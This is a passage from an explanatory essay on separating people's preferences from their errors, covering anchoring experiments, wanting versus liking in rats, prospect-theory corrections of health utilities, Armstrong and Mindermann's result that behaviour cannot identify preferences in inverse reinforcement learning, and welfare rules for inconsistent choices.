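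Competition did not remove the inconsistency either. In groups of six to eight, students bid against each other for the chance to be paid for listening to noises. Bids converged within each group, but at levels that differed between groups. Groups that had first considered a payment of $1 received an average of 59 cents per noise, compared with 8 cents for groups that had first considered 10 cents.

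Ariely and colleagues conclude that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices, that almost anything can determine where in that range her first answer falls, and that she then keeps her later answers consistent with the first. She could satisfy Samuelson's axiom by remembering what she chose before. Some preferences do seem unaffected by the first number. It made no detectable difference when participants ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk.

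In a follow-up, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same three researchers found that people could be unsure even whether an experience was good or bad. They asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear a professor read poetry, and others whether they would attend if they were paid $2. When the students learned that the reading was free, 35% of the first group wanted to come, compared with 8% of the second.

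Other researchers have had mixed results when repeating the original experiments. Bergman, Ellingsen and colleagues (2010) found that arbitrary numbers did shift what people would pay for consumer goods, though less for people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment with unpleasant noises and found a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) pooled the experiments on buying and selling prices and found a moderate average effect, so a threefold difference in the price of a keyboard is probably not typical. The argument about consistency does not depend on the size of the effect, because consistent choices can come from a good memory as well as from settled tastes.

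### Wanting without liking

Neither kind of experiment shows whether people would enjoy what they choose. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the early 1990s that the brain uses partly separate mechanisms to produce the urge to get something and the pleasure of having it. They call the urge "wanting," in quotation marks, to distinguish it from a considered wish.

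Their evidence comes mostly from rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Berridge and Robinson (1998) destroyed almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still showed the usual signs of enjoying sugar when the experimenters put it in their mouths. Wyvell and Berridge (2000) instead raised dopamine activity with small injections of amphetamine. A cue for sugar then made the rats work much harder to get it, although they showed no more pleasure in the taste.

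In a later experiment, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that a metal lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to induce a state of salt deficiency that the rats had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed up to it and nibbled it, before they could learn that salt now tasted good. Their attraction could not have been a prediction based on past pleasure, because every past experience had been bad.

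According to the theory, repeated drug use makes the "wanting" system oversensitive to cues, so a smoker may crave cigarettes more as she enjoys them less. This offers a physical explanation for the extra pull of 3.2, which counts as a taste for smoking under noisy rationality. It would not make her craving an error of reasoning, since she might accurately predict how little she will enjoy the cigarette.

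The evidence in humans is weaker. Litt, Khan and Shiv (2010) found that people who had just failed to win a prize would pay more for it than people who had won, but were more likely to trade it away once they had it. However, Pool, Sennwald and colleagues (2016) reviewed the human studies and found that many measured "liking" by asking how pleasant people expected something to be, which is closer to measuring a forecast than measuring pleasure. Even a perfect measure of liking would settle what the smoker actually prefers only for those who, unlike Harsanyi, measure a person's good by happiness.

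### Correcting a patient's answer

An analyst who knows the direction of a bias can try to correct for it. The most fully developed early attempt comes from health economics. Officials who divide a budget between treatments often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, in which a year in a health state with utility 0.9 counts as nine-tenths of a year in full health. They estimate these utilities by asking people about hypothetical gambles.

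Suppose a patient says she values living with a chronic illness for certain exactly as much as a treatment with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. Under expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If full health has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, the treatment is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the illness must also have a utility of 0.9.

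An analyst can check this by reversing the question and asking which certain state of health is as good as the same gamble. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, devised a consistency test of this kind. A consistent patient would name the illness she started with, but people usually name a better state of health.

*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposed a correction that uses Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size (loss aversion). People also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Bleichrodt and colleagues assume that a patient who begins with a certain state of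 health treats that state as her reference point.

Call the utility of the illness U. Full health is then a gain of 1 − U, and death is a loss of U. Let w(p) be the weight she gives to a gain with probability p, v(1 − p) the weight she gives to a loss with probability 1 − p, and L the factor by which losses count for more. She is indifferent when the gain and the loss balance:

w(p) × (1 − U) = L × v(1 − p) × U.

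Multiplying out the left-hand side and collecting the terms that contain U gives w(p) = U × (w(p) + L × v(1 − p)), and therefore

U = w(p) / (w(p) + L × v(1 − p)).

With no loss aversion (L = 1) and no distortion of probabilities, the denominator is p + (1 − p) = 1, so U = p, as in expected utility theory.

To put a number on U, an analyst needs values for the weights and for L. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated that L is 2.25 and that the weight on a probability p is

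p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g),

where g is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For the patient's answer, w(0.90) is about 0.712 and v(0.10) about 0.170, so

U = 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) ≈ 0.65.

On this account she treats a 90% chance of recovery as if it were 71% and a 10% chance of death as if it were 17%, and then counts the loss at more than double. She therefore demands very good odds before she will gamble, and anyone who applies expected utility theory to her choice will mistake her caution for contentment with the illness. Correcting for loss aversion alone would give 0.80, and for the probability weights alone 0.81. Making both corrections raises the value of a year free of the illness from 0.10 to 0.35. This matters for budgets because a cure would look three and a half times as valuable.

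The same model predicts the patient's answer when the question is reversed, so that she is given the gamble and must name a certain state of equal value. Because she has no certain state to start from, she sees every outcome as a gain over death and values the gamble at w(0.90), or 0.71. She therefore names a state with a utility of 0.71, which is better than the illness at 0.65. In their own experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that their correction removed the discrepancy between the two methods.

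That is a success for the model, but two corrected answers can agree and both be wrong. Bleichrodt and colleagues concede that "there is no gold standard for utility". The result also depends heavily on parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from 25 graduate students making choices about money. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 published estimates of loss aversion and got an average of about 1.96, which would put the illness at 0.68. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart reanalysed data from a smaller set of experiments and got 1.31, which would put it at 0.76. In *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) argue that critics who find little loss aversion often use definitions that mix it with other parts of the theory. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout think the 1992 version of the theory explains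 laboratory data poorly.

Even with better estimates, the analyst has to decide which parts of the model are errors. Robert Sugden points out in *Debiasing or regularisation?* that in Tversky and Kahneman's version of prospect theory, people also respond less to each extra dollar the further they are from the reference point. Bleichrodt and colleagues leave this effect out and attribute any remaining dislike of risk to the utility function. If an analyst included the effect and treated it as another bias, almost all caution about modest sums would count as error, and people's choices between gambles would reveal very little about their utilities.

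### The rational agent inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, object to the whole idea of recovering true preferences in this way. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. Removing the shell's distortions should then reveal the inner agent's consistent preferences. But economists who use this model have offered no psychological evidence that the inner agent exists.

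Their main example is a man in a cafeteria who takes whichever is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. Even with complete information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control, he might still feel more like eating whatever he sees first. He has made no mistake in reasoning, so correcting his reasoning would not produce a single ranking of cake and fruit.

Sugden makes a similar point about expected utility theory, which requires a person's choices to be consistent but doesn't identify which of the many consistent rankings is hers. He imagines a survey respondent whose leaning between two options reverses when the question is reworded. When told that she is inconsistent, she replies that she has no firm preference and asks why she needs to reconsider. An interviewer might persuade her to pick one option, but it would be hard to show that he had helped her find a preference she already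 had.

Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists who correct for errors do not have to believe in an inner agent. They can treat corrected preferences as evidence about what would be good for a person without supposing that those preferences exist in her mind. This answers the psychological objection, but economists then need some other reason to think that the corrected preferences reflect what is good for her, and consistency alone is not enough.

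Another reply is to define mistakes more narrowly. For Douglas Bernheim, a choice is mistaken if the person misunderstood the options, given the information she had, and would choose differently in a setting where she understood them. That definition works well for Harsanyi's patient who asks for the wrong medicine. Sugden doubts that it covers the weighting of probabilities, because participants in those experiments read the exact odds on the page and evidently know them, even though they behave as if they had them wrong.

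Sugden nevertheless thinks that Bleichrodt and colleagues' method is defensible if it is described as "regularisation" rather than "debiasing". Under debiasing, 0.65 is the patient's true utility and 0.90 is a distorted report of it. Under regularisation, 0.65 is an index that a public official constructs. The official picks a model that describes people's choices reasonably well, keeps the part he judges relevant to welfare, and sets the remaining parameters to values that make the results consistent. If someone's preferences are already consistent, he leaves them unchanged. Bleichrodt and colleagues come close to this view when they say that the inconsistencies are faults in the measuring instruments, not irrationality in the person answering.

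The arithmetic is the same on both readings, but they justify different uses of the result. A health service has to divide its budget, and citizens can reasonably expect it to use one consistent set of values. A private individual has no such duty and may consider each choice separately. So an official can use 0.65 to compare treatments without claiming that the patient was wrong to refuse a gamble. Sugden says that if the official wants to steer her own decisions, he should admit that he is applying his standard of consistency and not hers. He could also choose a different standard, such as fitting expected utility theory directly to people's choices, and might get a different number.

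### Discovered or constructed preferences

This dispute reflects two views of what an experimenter measures. In the first, people have stable preferences but express them badly. The economist Charles Plott (1996) proposed that people discover their preferences through practice and feedback, so their later answers are more reliable than their confused early ones. In the second, which Slovic (1995) set out in *The Construction of Preference*, people often work out a preference only when somebody asks for one, and the method of asking helps shape it.

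Markets ought to help decide between these views, because they provide practice and feedback. Cox and Grether (1996) found that preference reversals largely faded when people priced bets in repeated auctions, which seems to show people discovering their preferences. But participants also adjusted their bids towards the market price, and in Ariely and colleagues' auctions the bids converged on a level that depended on an arbitrary number. People may therefore come to agree because they learn what others are bidding, without learning anything about their own preferences.

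People can choose inconsistently even when their underlying preferences are stable. *Boundedly Rational Expected Utility Theory*, by Navarro-Martinez, Loomes and colleagues, models a person who has a set of preferences, each of which obeys expected utility theory. When she faces a choice, she samples from this set repeatedly until she is confident enough to decide, so her choices vary even though her underlying preferences are orderly. However, the model contains no single true ranking for an analyst to recover.

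The experiments fit best with a mixture, in which people firmly prefer some things to others but have only a rough idea of what they are worth. Almost everyone valued the keyboard above the trackball, whatever their social security number, and Morris and colleagues' renters could say quite accurately how much each feature of a home mattered to them. People find it harder to state their preferences as money prices or odds of death, because few have had to do so before. If the patient has a precise utility for her illness, better estimates of her loss aversion will bring an analyst closer to it. If she has only a range, more data can show how wide it is, but someone still has to choose the figure for the budget.

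## What choices alone cannot show

An analyst can correct a patient's answer for loss aversion only after deciding that loss aversion is an error and not part of what the patient wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to tell which it is.

The paper belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works out a reward function from behaviour. It assumes an analyst with better data than anyone will ever have, who knows how a person's environment works and what she would do in every possible situation. The full list of what she would do is her policy, π. The analyst can already predict everything she does, so his remaining task is to explain π with two components. One is a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation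 a number between −1 and 1. The other is a decision process p (a "planner" in the paper), which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair of p and R explains her behaviour if p(R) = π.

For any reward function, some decision process turns it into her policy π. To prove this, let p be the process that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so her behaviour cannot rule out any reward function. It also rules out few decision processes, only those that cannot produce π from any reward function.

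Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever a helper does on her behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the helper's loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss. To see why, take the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst outcomes, and the same function with its sign reversed. The best outcome under one is the worst under the other, so the helper's losses under the two functions add up to the whole gap, and at least one of them must be half of it or more.

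### Three absurd explanations that fit

Suppose the smoker's policy covers only two situations. She smokes when she is alone at home in the morning and doesn't smoke when she is holding her sister's baby. Armstrong and Mindermann give three "degenerate" explanations that fit any policy, including this one.

| Explanation | Reward for what she does | Reward for the alternative | How she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
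| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Smokes at home and abstains near the baby, whatever the rewards |
| Perfectly greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Perfectly anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Three different accounts of what a person wants and how she chooses all predict her behaviour perfectly. If she is indifferent, she cares about nothing and acts by rote. If she is greedy, she wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. If she is anti-greedy, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. Nobody would believe the first or last account about a real person.

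The greedy explanation is the closest to ordinary practice because it takes choices at face value. Noisy rationality has a version of this explanation too. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) point out that an analyst can fit any behaviour by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. For the woman who smokes on 90 mornings out of 100, this gives the same "taste" for smoking as before, about 2.2.

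A more sensible explanation is that she would rather not smoke in either situation, but gives in to her craving when she is alone. This has a mirror image, in which she wants to smoke in both situations, succeeds at home and fails near the baby. To construct it, the analyst reverses the sign of every reward and makes the decision process treat each reward as its opposite. The two minus signs cancel:

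(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

If we consider only two situations, she might really want the opposite of what she chooses. But applied to the rest of her life, that explanation implies that she wants to be run over and mistakenly looks both ways at every road.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Several theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

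Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy is a million bits long. Any pair that explains her also yields her policy, because a program can run p on R. If that instruction takes 20 bits, every such pair must be at least 999,980 bits long, because a shorter pair would give a shorter program for the policy. A program that already contains the policy needs only a few more instructions to build an absurd explanation, such as "reward whatever the policy prescribes" and "pick the highest reward". If these take 50 bits, the absurd explanation is at most 1,000,050 bits long, so it is no more than 70 bits longer than the simplest explanation. Reversing an explanation takes only two minus signs, so simplicity also does little to show whether she wants something or its opposite.

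Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for programming languages that can express these few operations briefly. The condition is needed because a program's length depends on the language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0 and all others are enormously long. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a "reasonable" language, so the paper calls a language reasonable if the operations add no more than a small constant to a program's length. How small is left to intuition. In ordinary languages, for example, picking the largest of several numbers takes only a short loop.

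They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, and they give three arguments. First, a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in every situation, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay, and why it matters more for chocolate than for wine. Second, it depends on judgements about rationality that could easily have been different. Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave people a famous puzzle about choice under risk and found that people disagreed about which answer was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Third, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating preferences from errors.

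These arguments show that the sensible explanation is long, but not that it is longer than its rivals. Human behaviour is complicated too, and if the brain really produces it from goals and biases, the shortest program for it might do the same. The sensible explanation would then be the simplest, with the absurd ones slightly longer. But if the difference were only a few dozen bits, switching to another reasonable programming language could reverse the order. Under the usual rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so the analyst's conclusion could depend heavily on the choice of language.

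Other measures of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours the indifferent explanation, whose rewards are all zero, and limiting only the complexity of the decision process favours the greedy one. Requiring the two components to be equally complex excludes all three absurd explanations but allows hybrids, such as one in which a woman is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

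### An ambiguity that more data can resolve

In inverse reinforcement learning, different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Other ambiguities matter, but further observation can remove them.

Suppose a woman walks to a café every morning and buys a coffee. The walk costs her 2 and the coffee is worth 10, so the trip is worth 8. An analyst could instead add 12 to the reward for walking there and subtract 12 from whatever she does next. Walking is now worth 10, buying the coffee −2 and leaving without one −12. The trip is still worth 8, and she makes the same choice at each step. In general, an analyst can pick any function h that assigns a number to each situation and replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action *a* in situation *s* with

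r(s, a) + d × (expected h of the next situation) − h(s),

where d is the discount factor, the weight she gives to the next period compared with this one. Her best policy does not change. (In the café example, h is 12 at the café and 0 at home, and d is 1.)

Now suppose roadworks send her back to her front door each time she sets out. She would stop trying if she only wanted coffee, but keep going if she loved the walk. As Rawat and Rust explain, Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal her rewards up to a constant.

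That proof assumes the analyst knows how she makes decisions. If he doesn't, and she keeps setting out, he can't tell whether she loves walking or has a habit she regrets. Observing her in more environments would only show him more of her policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even if he knows all of it.

### The missing information

In a short post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong gives what he considers a simpler version: preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, write this as

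H(R, p) > H(π),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Because the pair determines the policy, H(R, p) equals H(π) plus whatever uncertainty about the pair remains once the policy is known. If four explanations fit the policy and are equally likely, two bits remain. Watching the person for longer reduces uncertainty about the policy, but cannot supply those two bits.

One reader objected that behaviour also contains much information unrelated to preferences. The reply was that "people are fully rational and always do what they want" explains all of that behaviour and is simpler than any explanation that includes biases. That reply again relies on the unproved conjecture. The inequality shows that something is missing from behaviour, but a preference for simplicity might still supply it.

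The philosopher Donald Davidson describes a similar problem in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), where an interpreter doesn't know a speaker's language and has no detailed information about the speaker's beliefs. A sentence spoken in the rain might mean that it is raining, or the speaker might wrongly believe it is dry and be saying so. The interpreter therefore has to work out meanings and beliefs together, much as an analyst has to work out preferences and errors together.

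Lewis (1974) gave his interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would have done in other circumstances. The interpreter must use these facts to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Under one of Lewis's principles, the interpreter ascribes beliefs and desires that make Karl's behaviour rational. On its own, this would permit the greedy explanation, since a man who wants exactly what he does is always rational. Under another, the principle of charity, the interpreter ascribes the beliefs and desires that we would have in Karl's place. This rules out the greedy explanation, but only by assuming that Karl is like us. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admitted that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", as if Karl were the only one of his kind. Evidence about other people does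 help if Karl resembles them.

Some philosophers conclude that there is no single correct interpretation. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces this view to the work of W. V. Quine. If they are right, the smoker may have no single true pair of preferences and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows only that her behaviour would not reveal the true pair even if there were one.

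### Where the missing assumptions might come from

People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this consistent with the theorem. It applies to human observers too, so people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. One example, from Gorman and Armstrong, is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Others concern which wishes take priority, such as putting moral values before matters of taste.

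A complete list of the right assumptions would be too long to write by hand. Armstrong suggests that an AI system that understood human concepts might only need to be told to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. When a reader asked whether this would yield the right assumptions, Armstrong replied that it would not, but that it would get much closer than other approaches.

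Shared assumptions are enough to dismiss the three absurd explanations, since nobody thinks the smoker is indifferent to everything. They help less when sensible people disagree. An outsider who has seen only relapses could not tell which of Harsanyi's addicts would, on reflection, want to quit. Views about behaviour also vary with culture. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Miller (1984), who found that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways.

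Analysts can also start with people whose goals are obvious. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. Given that goal and some further assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, researchers can infer from where they serve how well they think each serve works. *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers*, a forum post, proposes doing this on a large scale by paying a representative sample of people to perform tasks with simple goals. Researchers would learn how people make mistakes on these tasks, then allow for the same mistakes when inferring what people want elsewhere. According to the post, any bias they missed would end up among the inferred values. The method also assumes that people make decisions in the same way when they aren't given a goal, but a smoker who plays a laboratory game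 well may still be unable to resist a cigarette.

#### Evidence from the brain

Two people can behave identically for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a full house and will lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, matching his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that she will lose. Since her decision fits both of these opposite wishes, it might help to look at how the brain reaches a decision.

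If Alice were a computer program, her code could show what she wants. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below half. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents that. An analyst who mistook it for the chance of losing would infer the opposite of what Alice wants, and neurons aren't labelled at all. In a discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the brain would not help without a rule for translating brain states into beliefs, preferences and biases.

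Philosophers have made some progress on such rules. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers explains that on many theories, what a mental state represents depends on the information it carries, how it is used, or both. If activity in part of Alice's brain rose and fell with the strength of her cards but did not change with Bob's manner, that would be some evidence that she was judging by the cards. Chalmers says that theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts, and that theories based on use often fail to settle what a state represents. Brain evidence may therefore be a better guide to what Alice noticed than to what she wanted.

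Even if Berridge and Robinson are right about what causes the smoker's craving, whether the craving is one of her preferences or an obstacle to them is still a normative question, which we could not answer with a better brain scan.

#### Treating words as special

Asking Alice whether she wants money or Bob does not settle the question by itself, because speaking is also behaviour and her policy already includes everything she would say. The indifferent explanation accounts for the smoker's "I want to quit" as easily as for her cigarettes, since under it she does both by rote. Her words count against it only if the analyst assumes that people's statements about what they want tend to be true.

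This is probably the most useful normative assumption available, but it needs limits. The survey evidence suggests trusting what people say about familiar features of a choice more than what they say about hidden influences or sums of money. That evidence comes from comparing people's words with their behaviour, which requires judging which of the two was mistaken.

### When experience is distorted

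An observer who knows how someone makes decisions and what she is trying to achieve may still be unable to tell that she is biased. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this for a "bandit" problem, in which a person repeatedly chooses between options that succeed at fixed but unknown rates. She learns by Thompson sampling. For each option, she draws one value at random from the range of success rates she considers plausible. She then chooses the option with the highest draw and updates her beliefs when she sees the result. The observer sees her choices but not the results.

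Suppose a patient is choosing between two creams for a rash. She wrongly takes tingling as a sign that a cream is working. It tingles on 20% of the occasions when it works (u = 0.2) and on 60% of those when it doesn't (v = 0.6). If a cream really works at a rate m, she perceives success at a rate of

u × m + v × (1 − m).

For a cream that works 80% of the time, this is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28. For one that works 40% of the time, it is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44, so she comes to favour the cream that works half as often.

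An unbiased patient whose creams actually work 28% and 44% of the time would make choices that look the same. Both patients start with the same beliefs, so they have the same probability of choosing a given cream on the first day. They also have the same probability of recording a success with that cream, and they update their beliefs in the same way. The same is then true on the second day and every day after that. Someone who sees only their choices can therefore only guess which patient is biased.

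A fixed distortion like this does not always mislead an observer about which option is better. The gap between the perceived rates is (u − v) times the gap between the true ones, here −0.4 × 0.4 = −0.16. The ranking therefore reverses only when u is less than v, meaning that failures look like successes more often than successes do. If u is greater than v, the patient still comes to favour the better cream, though perhaps more slowly.

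The result also depends on the observer not seeing the outcomes. A doctor who could examine the rash would see that the patient was using the worse cream. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations, an observer who saw the true outcomes could tell biased users from unbiased ones, while statistical classifiers that saw only actions had 50% accuracy. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is different because their analyst knows everything about the environment but doesn't know how the person makes decisions.

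#### Testing people with staged failures

Confirmation bias varies with what the person already believes. In the paper's model, the more confident a user is in an option, the more likely she is to perceive its failures as successes. She may then keep choosing an inferior option forever. An observer who can interfere with the results can expose this by making her favourite option fail several times in a row.

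Suppose a user's beliefs are equivalent to having seen an option succeed five times and fail once, so she expects it to succeed 83% of the time. If she is unbiased, 16 staged failures lower her estimate to 5/22, or 23%, and she will probably choose something else. If she perceives all 16 as successes, her estimate rises to 21/22, or 95%, and she will probably choose the option again. Biechy and colleagues prove that when confirmation bias is strong enough, the observer can make the next choice as reliable a test of bias as they want by staging enough failures in a row. In their simulations, about 16 failures were enough to classify 95% of users correctly. A version that let users choose freely took 27 rounds but imposed fewer than 10 failures on the average unbiased user.

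These simulated users had such an extreme bias that one who began with an estimate of 83% would recognise fewer than one failure in 3,000. When the researchers weakened the bias enough, the gentler test did not reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds.

Staged failures do not always reveal a fixed distortion. Someone who overlooks some successes but always recognises a failure (v = 0) records every staged failure correctly, as her unbiased counterpart does, and Biechy and colleagues prove that the two remain indistinguishable. Staged successes might expose her, since she would miss some of them, but the paper considers only failures. The patient with the creams has v = 0.6, so she would perceive about six in ten staged failures as successes. Her counterpart would perceive none as successes, so their choices should eventually diverge. The paper does not establish how quickly this would happen,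 which interventions work best in such cases, or whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from choices alone, without interfering.

The test requires the observer to know how much evidence the user already had. An unbiased user who has seen 500 successes and 100 failures also begins with an estimate of 83%, but 16 more failures lower it only to 81%, so she would stay with her choice and look biased. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that real people's choices also reflect habits, attitudes to risk and changing goals, and that 16 failures in a row would make many users give up. They would prohibit fabricated outcomes and test people only with their consent, when little is at stake, using counter-evidence that participants can check.

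## Ranking options when presentation changes the choice

Every method of separating preferences from errors needs a normative assumption, but some assumptions are much weaker than others. Economists who study framing have tried to find out how little they can assume and still learn something about people's preferences. They start from inconsistent choices. If someone has a settled preference but chooses differently when a form is reworded, at least one of her choices must be wrong, and the pattern of changes may help an analyst work out which.

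### Trusting only the choices that agree

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a cautious rule under which an analyst may rank *x* above *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, however the options are presented.

Suppose the man who chooses whatever is at the front of the cafeteria counter can have cake, fruit or crackers. With the cake in front, he likes cake best, then fruit, then crackers. With the fruit in front, he swaps the first two. He never takes crackers when he could have cake or fruit, so the rule ranks both above crackers. But he sometimes takes cake when he could have fruit and sometimes the reverse, so the rule doesn't rank those two. If the cafeteria puts the crackers in front one day and he takes them, the rule no longer ranks any of the three above another. A new observation can remove a ranking but never add one, and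 a single unusual choice can remove a ranking no matter how many earlier choices were consistent with it.

The rule still works when choices go round in a circle. Suppose that, whatever the layout, a woman picks cake over fruit, fruit over crackers and crackers over cake, and picks cake when offered all three. She never takes fruit when there is cake, or crackers when there is fruit, so cake ranks above fruit and fruit above crackers. Cake and crackers stay unranked, because she has taken each when the other was available. The ranking itself can never form a circle. If it did, every option in the circle would rank below another, so she could not choose anything when offered the whole group, and she always chooses something.

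Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no rule can rank more pairs than theirs without overruling some choice. If an analyst ranks cake above fruit even though the man once chose fruit when cake was available, she is treating that choice as a mistake.

The more presentation moves people, the more choices this caution leaves unranked. Suppose a student would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after thinking of a low number and up to $56 after a high one. At $10 she buys it either way, so buying ranks above not buying. At $60 she declines either way, so the ranking is reversed. At any price between $16 and $56, her choice depends on which number she thought of, so there is no ranking. If the numbers moved her limit only from $35 to $37, the options would be unranked only at prices between those two.

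### Setting suspect choices aside

A smoker who plans today to quit next month, but smokes when the day comes, has chosen both quitting and smoking, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not rank either above the other. They note that some people would trust her earlier choice because she made it at a distance from temptation, while others would trust the later one because people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. Asking her which choice should count does not help, because she would have to answer in advance, and that answer would also be a choice made at a distance.

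An analyst who wants a fuller ranking has to discard some choices. Bernheim and Rangel would discard those in which the person misunderstood her options. In one of their examples, a man chooses *x* when he hears the options described and *y* when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, we would go by his choice of *x*. In another, American visitors to Britain look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if the person made it in a suspect situation and her choices in sound situations contradict it.

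Nobody disputes that the tourists are making a mistake, but addiction is harder to judge. Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user encounters drug-related cues, so analysts should rely on choices made away from those cues. If analysts ignore what a smoker does with a packet in front of her, they will conclude that she prefers to quit. But if Berridge and Robinson are right about craving, she may crave a cigarette without misjudging how rewarding it will be. Bernheim and Rangel add in a footnote that impairments that stop people from doing what they want may also be relevant. To apply that to the smoker, an analyst would already need to know what she wants.

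Another approach is to let people identify their own mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, and then had them choose between lotteries. Participants could reconsider choices that broke a rule they had endorsed, and many revised them to fit the rule. These revisions are better evidence of error than an economist's opinion that people ought to be consistent. But a revision is also a choice, so giving it priority over the original is a normative assumption, though a fairly modest one.

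### Modelling the distortion

Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, says economists need a reliable "way to disrespect choice" here, borrowing the phrase from Manzini and Mariotti. In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (2014), Manzini and Mariotti argue for getting it from an explicit model of how people decide. Rubinstein and Salant show how this can work in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioral Datasets* (2009). They assume that a person has one underlying ranking, which some process distorts. For each possible underlying ranking, they list all the rankings that the process could lead her to display. They keep only the underlying rankings that could have produced everything she displayed. If none could, they reject the assumed process.

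Their main example works with any three options. Suppose a takeaway sells curry, noodles and pizza. On Mondays a customer orders pizza if it is available and curry if not. On Fridays she orders curry if it is available and pizza if not. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks curry and pizza above noodles but can't rank them against each other.

Suppose instead that she is "satisficing", meaning she reads down the list and orders the first dish that is good enough, or the best available if none is. On Mondays she passes over curry to reach pizza, so curry isn't good enough. Pizza is either good enough or the best available, and in both cases she likes it more than curry. On Fridays she is less fussy and stops at curry. When there is no pizza on a Monday, she orders curry even though it isn't good enough. Noodles therefore can't be good enough either, and she must like them less than curry. Her ranking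 is pizza, curry, noodles.

This conclusion depends on the direction she reads. If she starts at the bottom of the list, Fridays are the days she is fussy, because she passes over pizza to reach curry, and the same orders show that curry is her favourite. Her orders fit both explanations, so an analyst would have to watch her read the menu to tell which is right.

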